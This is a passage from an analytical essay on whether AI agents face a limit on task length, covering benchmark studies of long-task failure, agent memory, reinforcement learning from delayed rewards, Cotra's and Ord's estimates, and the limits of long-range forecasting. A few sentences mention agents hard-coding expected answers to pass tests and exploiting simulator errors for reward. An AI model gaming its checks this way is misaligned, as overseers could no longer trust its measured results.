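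But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer set that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strong models showed a clearly rising failure rate. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent. If runs share some hidden influence, they succeed or fail together more often, and the failure rate appears to rise when it doesn't. METR never gives agents the same task at two lengths, so a $k$ above 1 might mean that agents get worse as they go on, or that an hour of human work is harder for an AI in a long task than in a short one.

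Which of these is true affects whether agents will level off. If agents deteriorate during a run, giving each part of the work to a fresh agent should help, but if long tasks are harder for them from the start, a fresh agent will struggle just as much.

### Experiments that lengthen a single task

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models deteriorate over a long task by giving them one that required no planning. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, it got some of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

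Because errors compound, a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model get through many more steps without a mistake. A model that makes an error in 1% of its steps has even odds of getting through 69 steps without one. Cutting the error rate to 0.1%, a gain in accuracy of less than one percentage point, extends that to 693 steps.

The failure rate per step also rose as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. Models that saw more errors in this record made more new ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5, a reasoning model, completed more than 1,000 steps in one go, while the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Reasoning before answering, which developers were already adopting for other purposes, therefore largely remedied one cause of the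 rising failure rate.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. The other eight followed a threshold or a cliff, where strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then broke down. A ceiling would require a cliff, but that pattern was the exception here. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model.

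In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents' success held up or declined gently as tasks first got longer, then dropped sharply towards near-total failure. This happened in all four settings of the paper's benchmark, HORIZON, which has more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, or by joining several tasks into one. Two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, attempted each set three times. In the robot setting, an agent that could reliably move one colored block failed completely when it had to carry out three steps in a row.

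The length at which agents collapsed varied greatly. Agents working on websites collapsed after very few subtasks, while those working with operating systems and databases lasted longer. This is hard to reconcile with a general limit at three months or any other length. The horizontal axis also counts subtasks, not hours of human work or individual actions. Joining tasks adds work, such as checking that a later step hasn't undone an earlier one, so the number of things that can go wrong may grow faster than the number of subtasks. An agent with a constant failure rate per action would then appear to collapse suddenly as subtasks were added.

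Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that better base models alone are unlikely to fix these failures, and that agents need better planning, memory and checking. Their results aren't enough to establish this, because they compared only two models, both from 2025, and one is the small version in its family. To see whether a collapse is a fixed limit, we need to test older and newer models on the same tasks.

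### Whether the collapse moves

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison possible. It tested 17 models on 46 tasks done from a computer's command line, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a published experiment. Each task has graded subtasks, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the credit on 28.3% of the tasks (13 of 46) and full credit on 19.6%. On average, the models reached the 95% threshold on 6.4% of the tasks.

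Those percentages look dismal, but Li and colleagues made the test hard on purpose. They adjusted the tasks by running another recent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, until it struggled. The differences between successive models tell us more:

| Family | Tasks solved by the earlier model | Tasks solved by the later model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0 (Grok 4.20) | 13 (Grok 4.5) |
| GPT | 1 (GPT-5.4) | 7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
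| Kimi | 0 (Kimi K2.6) | 3 (Kimi K2.7 Code) |
| GLM | 2 (GLM 5.1) | 1 (GLM 5.2) |

With 46 tasks and one run each, a difference of one or two could be luck, but thirteen against none is too large to be luck. Whatever stopped Grok 4.20 on these tasks was not a fixed limit of language models.

The test's 90-minute limit also cut off 79% of the unsuccessful runs while the agent was still working. More time would not have saved all of them, because the runs that timed out had earned on average only 10% to 35% of the credit, depending on the model. In 14 other runs, the agent had earned at least three quarters of the credit but stopped early because it wrongly decided that it was finished.

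*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of such limits most clearly. It tests agents on 200 web tasks based on real people's browsing histories, such as finding ten New York knee surgeons, checking what each one operates on, and putting them in a spreadsheet. Each task has about six requirements, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. An AI judge scores the runs, and it agreed with human graders on 93% of the tasks checked.

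Jang and colleagues first stopped every agent after 100 steps, which took Claude Opus 4.6 about half an hour. It completed 44.5% of the tasks, and improvement seemed to taper off after about 80 steps. When they doubled the limit, its success rate rose to 76.5%, and it was as productive per step as before. Someone who had seen only the first 100 steps could easily have concluded that more steps wouldn't help.

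Extra steps did not help Qwen 3.5-9B, a small model whose weights are public. It completed one of 76 hard tasks within 100 steps and no more by 200, because it kept switching between browser tabs without finishing any part of the job. With more steps, Opus went from completing about 10% of the same tasks to 65%. A small model can thus stop improving after far fewer steps than a large one, much as the small models in Sinha's experiment did.

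Even if every Opus run that reached 200 steps had eventually succeeded, its success rate would have been 86%, with about one task in seven still failing for other reasons. In one run, Opus spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for a birthday weekend and never wrote the summary the user wanted. It also stalled on jobs with many parallel parts, such as a trip to all 30 major league baseball stadiums, where Jang and colleagues think subagents would help.

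The experiments give little support to a fixed limit on task length. But their tasks take agents minutes or hours, so the results can't rule out a new kind of failure that appears only after weeks of work.

### Mistakes that nobody acts on

Getting better at recovering from errors lengthens the tasks agents can complete, just as better accuracy does, and agents have a lot of room to improve at it. Wang, Wen and colleagues, whose study described the agent with the renamed account, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. A problem was flagged in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed it.

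The original errors came early, typically less than a fifth of the way through. But the study recorded only the earliest error that led to each failure, so an agent that made three or four such errors per run at a steady rate would produce about the same figure. The early timing therefore doesn't establish that $k$ is below 1, which would mean that an agent that survives the beginning is fairly safe.

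An AI model did the labeling, and some of the systems are old. Still, the findings fit those from the newer tests, where agents stopped too soon or never turned their research into a result. An independent reviewer who reads the record, as Sumner's reviewing agents did in the Bun port, could probably correct many of these failures. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough on its own in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

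### Forgetting, and what a longer memory would fix

A language model works from a context window, the text it can take in at once. In a long run, the record of what the agent has done outgrows the window, and the harness has to drop or summarize the oldest parts. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing three properties: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in, and whether information survives from one session to the next. For example, a harness with good summaries can get a model with a small window through a long task, and a model with a very large window may still retain nothing between sessions.

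Larger context windows help with only one kind of forgetting. Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish information that has left the window from information that is still there but that the agent ignores. An agent that scrolls through a long list may lose the first entries, and a larger window would help it keep them. Another agent, told never to touch a company's payment records, may later propose deleting part of that database even though the instruction is still in its window. That agent needs something that repeats the instruction at the right moment, or a reviewer who enforces it.

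Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, has an agent run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. None of the decisions is hard, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, or ten years of a worker's reading by Barak and Edelman's estimate of 2 million tokens a year. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that every model tested had some runs that failed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating itself.

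Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. The models also had tools for keeping notes, so running out of memory alone does not explain the failures. Typically, an agent acted on a false belief, such as thinking that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and never questioned it. Agents in the 95 runs also failed to use evidence that contradicted their beliefs.

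Simulated businesses suit the question better than most tests because early decisions about stock and prices affect the rest of the run. But a vending machine business is small, and an agent learns within simulated days whether a price was too high. Success would be stronger evidence that an agent can stay coherent than that it can plan decades ahead, as in choosing a harbor site.

### Learning on the job

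Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that even an agent that never lost a note or ignored an instruction would lack what makes employees valuable. New employees aren't much use for months. They become useful by learning from their failures, picking up how the organization works and getting a little better at many small things. But a language model starts each session with the abilities it had on the day of its release.

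Patel had spent many hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, and found that he could not coach them as he would coach a person. He compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by trying to play, hearing the result and adjusting. Imagine instead that each pupil gets one attempt, after which the teacher sends the pupil away and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched a saxophone. No pupil will play well from reading the instructions, however good they are.

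METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues, which gives some idea of how much this kind of knowledge helps. An agent that starts every job as a newcomer faces some of the same delay each time. That may not matter much in a three-month task that comes with a full description, but in a project that lasts for decades, most of what the staff know may never have been written down.

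This makes a ceiling at a few months more plausible than error rates do, because the obstacle would grow with the time a person has spent in a job. But it doesn't produce a sharp limit either, because the time it takes to learn a job ranges from a week to years.

One reply is that models do learn within a session. Patel agrees that they can become quite good at a task after several rounds of correction, but says they lose what they learned when the session ends. A written summary keeps some of it. He thinks such summaries work reasonably well for programming, where the code itself preserves most of the relevant facts, and badly for work that depends on taste or on knowing people. The guide and table that Claude and other agents wrote for the Bun port are examples of notes that worked, as he would expect in programming.

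Another reply is that an agent needs to learn less on the job if it has already read far more than any new employee could. It may also use its harness to search all of an organization's email before making a decision. Neither helps with things nobody recorded, such as which contractor can't be trusted.

After a model's release, developers could also let experience change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Chen and colleagues list the weights as one of three places to keep information, along with the context window and an external store of notes. While gathering papers for their survey, they found so little research on memory that lasts across sessions that they ran extra searches for it. They discuss learning through changed weights only in general terms and give it no category of its own. Most of the research they cover is about managing the information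 given to a model whose weights stay fixed.

The small amount of published research is weak evidence that the problem is hard, since companies often don't publish such work. But it leaves outsiders with little basis for predicting when agents will learn as employees do. In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

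If developers close the gap, agents could gain more from experience than people do. A port official who learns in her twelfth year that a certain kind of breakwater fails can tell her colleagues, but much of her other knowledge will be lost when she retires. A company could put the same lesson into every copy of a model at once, and those copies might be working on hundreds of harbors, but agents would still have to wait twelve years to see the breakwater fail.

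## Whether agents can be trained when results arrive late

The same twelve-year wait would hold up a developer who wanted to train a model to choose breakwaters. Reinforcement learning needs scores, and scores for long tasks are expensive because every attempt uses a lot of computing. For some tasks, the scores also arrive late, because nobody can tell for years whether the work was good. A developer with enough money can pay for the computing but would still have to wait until 2036 for the result.

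### How one score covers a thousand actions

*Credit assignment* means working out which actions led to a result. In a common method for language models, the model attempts the same task several times, say 16, and a grader gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program then subtracts the average score. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Finally, the program makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed one less likely, in proportion to those numbers. The change to the model's weights $\theta$ is

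$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\sum_{t=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar R$ is the average score, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability.

The number $R_i-\bar R$ is the same for all $N$ actions in an attempt. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and ruins the job at the 400th by deleting a file. Training makes all 1,000 less likely, including the sensible ones. Over many attempts, the penalties on sensible actions cancel out, because those actions also appear in successful attempts and the deletion doesn't.

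A rough model shows how many attempts that takes. Suppose success depends on $N$ separate choices that matter equally and together account for all the variation in results. Making one of those choices well then raises the chance of success by about $1/\sqrt N$, and it takes about $4N$ attempts to tell that effect from luck (at two standard errors). With 100 choices, each good choice raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, and 400 attempts are enough. With 10,000 choices, each raises it by one point, and it takes 40,000 attempts. Each attempt also takes about 100 times as long, so the total work grows 10,000-fold.

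Real tasks are easier to learn from than this, because a few choices usually matter far more than the others, and a model that learns not to delete files in one task will mostly leave them alone in the next. But Chen and colleagues found that, in all six areas of research they surveyed, a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Even when half the attempts succeed, the results can reveal little about any one action. This is a separate difficulty from Barak and Edelman's dead ends, where almost no attempt succeeds.

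### Cotra's effective horizon length

Before today's agents existed, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) took this problem into account in estimating the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. One term in the estimate was the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra's list of things that lengthen it, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, includes rare or noisy scores and consequences that take a long time to play out. The effective horizon length describes a training problem, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished agent can do.

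Her formula for the total computing $C$ is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the computing the model uses per second of experience, $H$ is the effective horizon length in seconds, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of trials needed to train a model with $P$ parameters (adjustable weights). The computing needed for training is therefore the number of trials times the length of each trial times the computing used per second.

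Cotra applied it to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She set $H$ at one hour and assumed about three billion parameters, which implies 65 billion trials and a cost of about $200 million. (Her printed calculation uses 100 billion parameters, apparently by mistake, since only three billion gives her total.) With the same model and number of trials, an effective horizon of one minute would cut the cost to about $4 million, and a horizon of one year would raise it to about $2 trillion.

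She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible for transformative AI, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. It changed her median estimate of the computing required by a factor of ten million. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, reports that she gave 15% weight to short horizons, 30% to medium ones, 20% to long ones and the rest to other methods. Her case for long horizons was that transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability through selection over whole lifetimes, so a developer might need trials lasting months or years to see which of two models learns better.

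The forecast centered on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges to be about twenty years too late. The main error was underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected it to make computing about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Horizon length hardly affected the date, because the short and long cases roughly cancel out, and a version of the model with only the medium case gives nearly the same date. The forecast's error is therefore poor evidence about whether long-horizon training is necessary.

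Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest horizons ruled out, since agents already do tasks of many hours without being generally as capable as people. That confuses Cotra's effective horizon with METR's time horizon. Next-word prediction has a tiny effective horizon, yet it gave models much of what they need for far longer tasks. AI Futures Project guessed that it made up perhaps 90% of training. Cotra expected short-horizon training to produce customer service agents and coding assistants, and the Bun port goes well beyond that. She thought efficient learning in unfamiliar territory might need long horizons, and Patel also finds that ability missing.

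Nobody knows what $H$ would be for planning a harbor. A comment under *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives two ways to estimate it, which are to run many training experiments on the task or to reason from the length of its feedback loops. The experiments are hard to get right even for OpenAI, according to the comment, and they are not feasible for a fifty-year plan.

### Ord's estimate in bits

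In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord quantified the scarcity of feedback in reinforcement learning by comparing it with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Each token of that text can teach the model at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt takes.

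The last row below extends his figures to a quarter's work, on the assumption that an agent's output grows in proportion to task length.

| Training | Tokens per result | Most a model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, later stage | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Long reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| METR's tasks of about 1.5 hours | 1 million (Ord's guess) | 0.000001 bits |
| Tasks of 500 hours | 330 million | 0.000000003 bits |

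The full bit arrives only when the model succeeds about half the time. If its chance of success is $p$, an attempt yields

$$I(p) = p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}$$

bits. At 99% success that is 0.08, so training an agent that is already reliable to be more reliable takes about twelve times as many attempts per bit. This bears on the 99% horizons that agents would need for very long projects.

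Ord warned that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn far less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. An agent nearly always benefits from knowing whether it succeeded, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth almost nothing.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds, using OpenAI's published benchmark data, that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing on each answer. It adds that a jump like those between early GPT generations might require a million times as much reinforcement learning, and connects this to the low information per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to the argument about costs by noting that the price of reaching any given level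 of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

A low yield of information doesn't by itself imply diminishing returns. If reinforcement learning always taught a model a million times less per token, training would be far less efficient, but each further doubling of spending would help as much as before. Returns get worse if the yield keeps falling, as it does when developers move on to longer tasks. That hasn't slowed the growth in measured horizons so far. In the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, a period that includes the publication of Ord's essay, METR's 50% horizon went from three hours to about twelve. Ord attributes such gains to reinforcement learning having started from a very low base, which let companies scale it up enormously. He expects further increases on that scale to become impractical soon.

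### Expensive results and slow results

A model learning to run month-long projects would get one bit of information from each. At 20 times human speed, a work month takes about eight hours, and a thousand copies of the model can attempt the project at once. The writer Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, calls learning from one bit per project "a slow way to make progress", which it would be if agents worked one at a time at human speed.

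Twenty times human speed is realistic for some work. Sumner estimated that the agents on the Bun port worked about 23 times as fast as one engineer. At 20 times human speed, a checkable task that would take a person 500 hours can be scored after 25 hours. The port cost $27.50 per hour of task length at list prices. At that rate, one attempt at a 500-hour task would cost roughly $14,000, and 40,000 attempts would cost about $550 million. That is a lot of money for one kind of task, but large AI companies can afford it, and they pay less than list price for their own models.

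The harbor is different. The table assumes agents at 20 times human speed and a developer who waits for each result before training again.

| Task | Run time | Wait for the result | Rounds of training in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port a program (500 hours), judged by its tests | 25 hours | almost none | about 3,500 |
| Plan a product launch (100 hours), judged by a year's sales | 5 hours | 1 year | about 10 |
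| Recommend a harbor site (300 hours), judged by ten years of traffic | 15 hours | 10 years | about 1 |

Faster chips would shorten the run times but wouldn't change the last row. Paying for more attempts wouldn't help much either, since nobody will build a thousand harbors to learn which sites were good. By the time the single round ends, shipping may have changed enough that the lesson from it no longer holds.

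Cotra wrote in 2020 that training on trials of several years would take too long in real time, so the model would have to run much faster than people and spend very little of its time with them. She imagined a model spending years of subjective time, and perhaps a few hours of calendar time, on a theorem or a novel that a person would then judge. That works because the quality of a proof doesn't depend on what happens after it is finished. AI Futures Project gives founding a company, leading a political campaign and fighting a war as examples of things a model can't practice a billion times a day in a data center.

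Feedback delay, the time between an action and the evidence of whether it was right, holds training back regardless of how much work the task contains. If this delay creates a ceiling at all, the ceiling will be on planning span, somewhere around the point where developers lose patience or run out of cases.

### Scoring the work in stages

The obvious remedy is not to wait until the end. In their command-line test, Li and colleagues scored each run by a weighted average over its subtasks:

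$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Each $r_k$ is the score on one subtask, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, so an agent can't easily score well by hard-coding the expected answers.

Of 782 runs, only 50 earned at least 95% of the credit, but another 491 made some progress. Pass-or-fail grading would have treated those 491 the same as the 241 runs that achieved almost nothing. By Ord's measure, a pass-or-fail result at this success rate carries about 0.34 bits of information, and sorting runs into these three groups raises that to 1.2. These figures pool all models and tasks, so they are only a rough guide to what one model could learn. Kimi K2.6 came close on five tasks, with a best score of 0.94, but passed none, so a developer training it on the final pass-or-fail result alone would have had no successes to reinforce.

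Li and colleagues used the scores to compare models, not to train them. The models' average partial credit correlated only moderately with their pass rates (rank correlation 0.74), so a model trained to collect partial credit may not become equally good at finishing tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that if the step scores used in training and those used in testing rest on the same idea of what counts as progress, a mistake in that idea will go unnoticed.

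Each of these tasks has a reference solution and checks written by someone who knew the right result. An examiner could also score a harbor recommendation in stages, for its depth survey, cost estimate and consultation with fishermen, but an agent could get full marks at every stage and still recommend a bay that later fills with silt.

### Estimating success before it happens

A developer can also train a second model to estimate, partway through a task, how likely it is to succeed. If $V(s_t)$ is the estimate after step $t$, the credit for the next step is

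$$A_t = V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose a harbor plan has an estimated 60% chance of success, and the agent then ignores a survey that found soft mud. If the estimate drops to 45%, the agent immediately loses 15 points for that step. The credits for all the steps add up to the final result minus the first estimate, so no credit is lost as long as the estimates are good.

But someone has to train the estimator on results. Game-playing programs can finish as many games as they need. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 7,000 years of play, by Cotra's count. She says it played strongly with an effective horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty. Rapid feedback was enough for it to beat people, mainly through fast combat. It helped much less with strategy over a whole game, the part of play that most resembles long-range planning, where the program was mediocre.

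People can also act as the estimator. Cotra compares this to small children, who brush their teeth because adults approve, years before the benefit shows. Similarly, an expert who knows which early choices lead to good harbors can reward those choices immediately. This passes on what somebody already knows, as when adults teach brushing because dentists have seen many old patients' teeth. Where experts disagree about what will matter in thirty years, a model trained on their approval will learn to produce plans that experts like, whether or not those plans would work. AI judges have the same limitation, and the one that Jang and colleagues used only had to assess an agent's finished work.

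### Simulators and old records

In a simulator, an agent can get feedback on a decade of work in the time the computer takes to simulate it, though the computing is expensive. Cotra mainly pictured long-horizon training this way, with many copies of an agent competing and cooperating for simulated years in rich artificial worlds. She cites a small early example in which OpenAI's agents played hide-and-seek and developed strategies that nobody had taught them. Vending-Bench simulates a long-running business, but it was built to test models rather than train them.

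How much an agent can learn this way depends on how wrong the simulator is. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 harbor plans and keeps the one with the best simulated result. If the simulator's errors are as large as the real differences between plans, the winner will look 4.6 standard deviations better than the average plan but will actually be about 2.3 better, which is still excellent. If the errors are ten times as large as the real differences, the winner will be only about 0.3 better. These figures assume random errors. Training makes the problem worse, because an agent rewarded for simulated success will look for situations in which the simulator overestimates results.

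Builders can check a tide simulator against next month's tides, but to check a simulator of fifty years of trade, they would have to wait fifty years or test it against historical trade data.

Developers could avoid the wait by training models on historical records, where the outcomes are already known. A developer could give a model the documents available in 1960, ask for a forecast of a port's traffic in 1990, and score it the same day. In principle, this method extends beyond checkable tasks, because forecasts are scored against what happened. But a model that has read about the port may already know the outcome, so the developer would need one trained only on older text. The records also cover only the site that officials chose, so they can be used to score a forecast for that site but not a proposal to build elsewhere. Finally, there are few independent cases, because a single change,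 such as the arrival of container ships, reached nearly all ports at about the same time.

Suppose the archives held 500 harbors with known outcomes. Recorded as passes and failures, those outcomes contain at most 500 bits, which pre-training can get from about 170 tokens, or a longish paragraph. This comparison understates the value of the outcomes because, as Ord described, their bits are more useful. A model can also learn by ordinary prediction from the yearly traffic, budgets and arguments in the archives. Still, 500 cases are very few by the standards of reinforcement learning.

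### Whether short tasks teach long ones

If skill at short tasks carried over to long ones, developers could avoid the wait altogether. Cotra gave two reasons in 2020 to expect some of this. A model trained on sums with more and more digits may find that the easiest way to get them right is to learn the rules of arithmetic, which work for any number of digits. And long-range skills may need few examples. If 9,999 of 10,000 training examples last one step and the remaining one lasts 10,000 steps, the average length is

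$$\frac{9{,}999\times1+1\times10{,}000}{10{,}000}\approx 2 \text{ steps}.$$

This makes the training cheap but no quicker. If the one long example is a harbor project, the developer still waits ten years for the result.

In 2026, Cotra made a stronger argument, that longer work is easier to divide. An hour of debugging is hard to divide because each step depends on everything before it. A month's project divides fairly easily, and projects of several years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If that is true of nearly all long projects, an agent that has mastered 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

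She also reports that METR's suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. That would be good evidence of transfer if Anthropic had trained the model only on shorter tasks, but as Ord notes, AI companies usually don't publish how long their training attempts are.

Ord expects skills to transfer less well from one task to another. Pre-training made models better at thousands of things that nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. Reinforcement learning has historically produced narrower skills. Training a DeepMind program on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another, and a program that played Go better than any human couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Ord points out that reinforcement learning's recent successes, in mathematics and programming, came in the subjects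 that companies chose to train on.

Evidence from present agents doesn't settle whether skills learned on easily checked tasks transfer to other work. Agents do worse on OpenAI's real research tasks than on METR's, and Redwood Research limits its forecast of horizons of years to decades to software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Both suggest limited transfer. But METR's raters saw models improve at designing evaluations, which no program can score. Perhaps programming skill carried over, or companies may have trained models on similar work with human graders. Evaluations can be judged within days, however, so even full transfer to that kind of work wouldn't show whether agents can handle projects whose results take years to arrive.

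### How people manage with so few trials

People learn to plan across decades although they see few such projects through. AI Futures Project attributes this partly to the experience people get with tasks of many lengths as they grow up, from walking across a room to writing term papers and keeping friends. It also suggests that people treat a big project as a series of smaller ones. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, built Facebook over twenty years by programming a website, then raising money, then hiring, and he changed course when something failed. On this account, planning for twenty years takes many short-range skills and a few general ones for choosing among them and learning new ones, rather than a separate skill. The Facebook example is weak evidence for this, because many people started websites and we hear about the ones that grew. But if the account is right, an agent needs to learn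 the general skills, which it can practice on projects that end within weeks.

People also inherit the results of evolution, which tested their ancestors over whole lifetimes for hundreds of millions of years. This is the best argument that long trials are necessary. But those ancestors faced problems like finding mates and avoiding predators, not choosing a site for a harbor, and Cotra notes that people can act on aims that reach well beyond one generation. Some of the ability that evolution produced must therefore carry over to much longer periods and quite different problems. It's unclear how much of it a model can learn from the writing of people who have it.

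The remaining difference is that people learn more from each case. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas the program AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of play by Cotra's figures, roughly 100,000 times as much. At that rate, a model would need half a million harbors to learn what an official learns from five. But the ratio comes from a program that knew only one game, and a language model would have read about thousands of harbors before working on its first. If models learned as much from each case as people do, they might learn as much as any official knows from a few hundred old harbors, and they wouldn't have to wait for new ones.

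## Whether anyone can plan across decades

An agent that had learned everything it could from old harbors might still be unable to predict how much cargo a new one will handle in fifty years, because the answer may depend on details that nobody can measure well enough today. In that case, unpredictability in the world would limit how far ahead the agent could plan, and better training or memory wouldn't raise that limit.

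### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A forecaster who starts with an error $\delta$ has an error of $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ days, where $\lambda$ is the rate of error growth. If $\Delta$ is the largest error she can tolerate, her forecast stays useful for

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

days. Suppose errors double every two days, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.35 per day. If her initial error is a hundredth of what she can tolerate, she can see 13.3 days ahead. Measurements ten times better add only 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement adds 6.6 more.

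Weather forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If errors double every two days, a forecaster who wanted to extend that limit to a year would need measurements $2^{175}$ times more accurate, a number with 53 digits. A smarter forecaster could reduce the errors but couldn't stop the remaining ones from growing.

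### From weather to societies

The formula gives no specific limit without a value for $\lambda$. If errors in a forecast of a port's traffic doubled every ten years, measurements ten times better would extend the forecast by 33 years. Nobody has measured such a rate for trade or politics, and Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they aren't claiming that real societies meet the full formal definition of chaos. Their argument depends only on sensitivity to small differences.

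Their own sketch of how skill relates to time span also leaves room for long-range skill. In it, the ability needed for the best possible forecast at first rises with the span, because distant events take more data and thought to predict. It drops only where the system becomes unpredictable and a simple rule does as well as any other method. So a skilled forecaster might gain more from her ability at five years than at one. Whether the drop comes before fifty years depends on what she is forecasting.

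Research by Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues gives a rough idea of how much further ahead skilled forecasters can predict. Hindustan Times reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, separated events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Reaching thirty years would take about 44 further gains in skill of that size if each added another 240 days, as the error formula suggests, or a little over two if each multiplied the span by five. We can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth.

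Chaos also hides single events more than it hides their odds. An engineer can't predict the date of the worst storm of the century, but she can estimate that a storm of a given size has a 1% chance of arriving in any year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 39\%,$$

and that is what she needs to decide how high to build the breakwater. The calculation assumes that the odds stay the same from year to year, which a changing climate may upset.

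### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast world politics over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last 25-year period ended. They picked subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

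Some questions were about how likely countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. The others, which Tetlock asked only in 1997, were about 40 possible changes to borders through secession, war or negotiation. The first round had 13 forecasters, including 4 experts on nuclear weapons. The second had 34, including 11 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

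Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$(f-x)^2.$$

Here $f$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The study compared people's forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other uses the frequency with which such changes actually occurred as its forecast for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

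| Subject and span | "No change" | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

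At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of a rule based on the true overall frequency. They gave an average probability of 72% where a country declared itself a nuclear power within that time, and 9% where it didn't. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but experts did no better than non-experts, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

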